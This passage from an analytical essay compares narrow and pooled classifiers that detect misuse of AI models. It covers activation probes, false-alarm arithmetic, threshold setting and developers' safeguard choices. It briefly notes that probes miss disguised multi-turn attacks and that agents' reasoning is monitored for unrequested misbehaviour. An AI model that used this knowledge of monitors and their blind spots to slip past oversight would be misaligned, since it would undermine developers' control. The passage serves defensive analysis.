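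To generalise, the probes needed both a better design and varied training data, including conversations that turn malicious over several messages and similar ones that never do. Even then, the preferred probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either detector alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

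Google used these findings when it added misuse probes to Gemini. In this work, detecting a single harm required expert labels, several kinds of conversation and a new design for long prompts. A pooled detector would probably need similar variety for every harm it covers, which would make it hard to build.

### Which harms current models guard

Anthropic's most capable public models, Fable and Mythos, are two versions of the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists more restricted topics for the earlier Fable 5, which redirects certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training another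 model on Claude's answers) to a less capable model. A revised system card from Anthropic adds requests about developing frontier language models to that list.

OpenAI safeguards GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later analysis of suspicious use. With the earlier GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that detect hacking from a model's activations. Its extra safeguards for biology date from 2025.

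Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for misuse involving CBRN weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. These levels trigger assessment and protective measures, which need not include a dedicated classifier. The best-documented dedicated classifiers in Gemini are the probes for hacking.

| Developer | Harms with dedicated safeguards | Main protection against other harms |
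|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Fable 5 series) | Biology, chemistry, hacking, distillation, frontier model development | Safety training |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Biology, hacking | Safety training, later detection, monitoring of the model's actions |
| Google (Gemini) | Hacking | Safety training |

Hacking appears in every row. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every company in this industry group names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

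For most other harms, the companies rely largely on the model's own behavior. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with fraud or with planning violent attacks, and refuses fewer harmless requests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports tests of the model's own answers to prompts about user wellbeing and bias. One exception is self-harm, where OpenAI also uses fast classifiers to find relevant content.

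OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning for risky actions wherever the model works as an agent. A serious alarm triggers a review that can interrupt the work. This monitoring covers requests on any subject, but it targets what the model does, including misbehaviour that no user asked for.

Under these arrangements, the crime game's studio has to solve most of its problem itself. The game's villains can plan a robbery without setting off a biology or hacking classifier, but to prevent hate speech the studio has to rely on the model's training or add its own detector.

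### How false alarms add up

Suppose a developer builds fourteen detectors: one for each of the twelve MLCommons hazards, one for hacking and one for emotional dependence. The system blocks a request if any of them fires. If each detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the share that $n$ detectors wrongly block is

$$F = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 0.5%, fourteen detectors block 6.8% of harmless requests. On a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day, that is about 680,000 mistakes instead of 50,000. To keep the total at 0.5%, each detector may err on only

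$$f = 1-(1-0.005)^{1/14} \approx 0.036\%$$

A developer can reach that rate by raising every threshold, but each detector will miss more harmful requests. Suppose harmless and harmful requests get normally distributed scores with the same spread and means four standard deviations apart, which gives an excellent AUROC of 0.998. Lowering the detector's false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.036% reduces the share of harmful requests it catches from 92% to 73%.

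Better detectors reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If fourteen detectors each matched the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's newer system, together they would flag about 0.7%, nearly twice the 0.38% reported for the first system. Cunningham and colleagues consider that 0.38% rate high enough to have limited the first system's use.

Computation is a weaker reason to limit the number of targeted harms. By their estimate, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A developer could run fourteen probes with very little added computation. However, if each probe independently escalated 5.5% of traffic, 55% of exchanges would reach the compute-intensive second stage.

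The totals are lower if the detectors make their mistakes on the same requests. This table keeps each detector's false-alarm rate at 0.5% and varies the share of its errors that all fourteen have in common:

| Share of errors in common | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Half | 3.7% |
| Four-fifths | 1.8% |
| All | 0.5% |

Real detectors probably fall somewhere in the middle. Harm probes often react to alarming words, so a question about killing a computer process might set off the detectors for violence, self-harm and weapons at once. A question about vaccines would probably set off only the biology detector.

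When two detectors target the same harm, the developer can average their scores instead of blocking whenever either fires. Independent errors then help because one detector can outweigh the other's mistake. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers.

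### One threshold or several

A pooled detector has a single false-alarm rate, so it can use the whole 0.5% instead of dividing it fourteen ways. But it also has a single threshold, and different harms need different thresholds.

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless request, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

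$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If helping with a biological weapon is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless question, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of seeking that help. If writing an insult is four times as bad as blocking a harmless question, the threshold is 20%. The developer should therefore block a request with a 5% chance of seeking weapons help but answer one with a 5% chance of seeking an insult. A detector that pools all harms into one score would rate both requests "5% unsafe", so the developer couldn't use that score to treat them differently.

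A single model with a separate output for each harm, like the seven-category classifier of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, allows a separate threshold for each. But the false alarms from its outputs add up just as they do with separate detectors.

Kramár and colleagues show how a developer might set one of these thresholds. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because attacks are very rare, these weights still treat a single missed attack as much worse than a single false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, missing one counts as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer guarding against a more common or less serious harm would need different weights.

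The best threshold for blocking is also lower when false alarms do less harm. When Fable 5's biology classifier fires, the user gets an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of a refusal. Anthropic can therefore block on weaker evidence than it could if every false alarm ended in a refusal. This works for biology because a weaker model gives less help with a weapon, but it wouldn't work for hate speech, which a weaker model can write just as fluently.

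### The case for narrow safeguards

Severity is the main argument. Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that its framework covers the domains where early research suggested severe risk was most likely. If developers can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, it makes sense to accept them first in guarding against harms like these.

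Another argument for concentrating on a few harms is that a developer can write precise rules for one subject more easily than for "unsafe content". Even within one subject, precise rules can take time to write. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model weeks or months earlier. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

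But better rules can't always separate dangerous work from legitimate research. Growing a pathogen is part of making a live vaccine, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. After the update, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, although many came from legitimate researchers. Narrow safeguards are still easier to refine because specialists can work on one subject at a time.

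The work on Gemini also depended on experts to distinguish attacks from security exercises. A company can recruit specialists for two or three subjects and check their labels closely. Doing the same for fourteen subjects would take far more people, and for a category such as hate, the specialists might disagree about what counts.

Narrow safeguards also make it easier to hold a developer to account. Under a safety framework, a developer can commit to stronger protection once a model reaches a set level of hacking ability. For example, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 lighter cyber safeguards than its most capable models because Sonnet 5 is less able to carry out attacks. Outsiders can ask whether the model reached the level and whether its safeguards passed their tests, but they have much less to check if a developer only promises to block "unsafe content".

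Separate safeguards also let a developer lift one without lifting the others. Mythos lets approved biologists and security specialists do work that Fable blocks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra blocks the creation of exploits for now, but that OpenAI plans to give trusted users wider access eventually. With one pooled detector, relaxing the threshold for a security researcher would also relax it for biological weapons.

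### What narrow safeguards leave open

Harms outside the chosen domains get weaker protection, and companies choose different domains. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, but Axios doesn't list it among the subjects Fable 5 routes to another model. Claude's training may still lead it to refuse requests for help with manipulation, but no dedicated classifier would catch the ones it doesn't refuse.

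Each narrow safeguard also needs upkeep. Anthropic changed the boundary for biology within months of Fable 5's launch, and the one for hacking when it released Fable 5.1, which lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A new model also generally needs a newly trained probe, because its activations are different. A developer with safeguards for fourteen harms would have to revise and test fourteen sets of rules, data and thresholds for each release.

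Narrow detectors can miss misuse that spans several domains. A fraud campaign might combine hacking, impersonation and persuasion, with no part serious enough to set off its own detector. Suppose the hacking and fraud detectors each give a conversation a 40% chance of being harmful, and each blocks only above 50%. Neither would block it, but if the two possibilities are independent, the chance that the conversation is harmful in at least one way is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. A general detector running beside the narrow ones could block it, but the developer would have to tolerate its false alarms as well as theirs.
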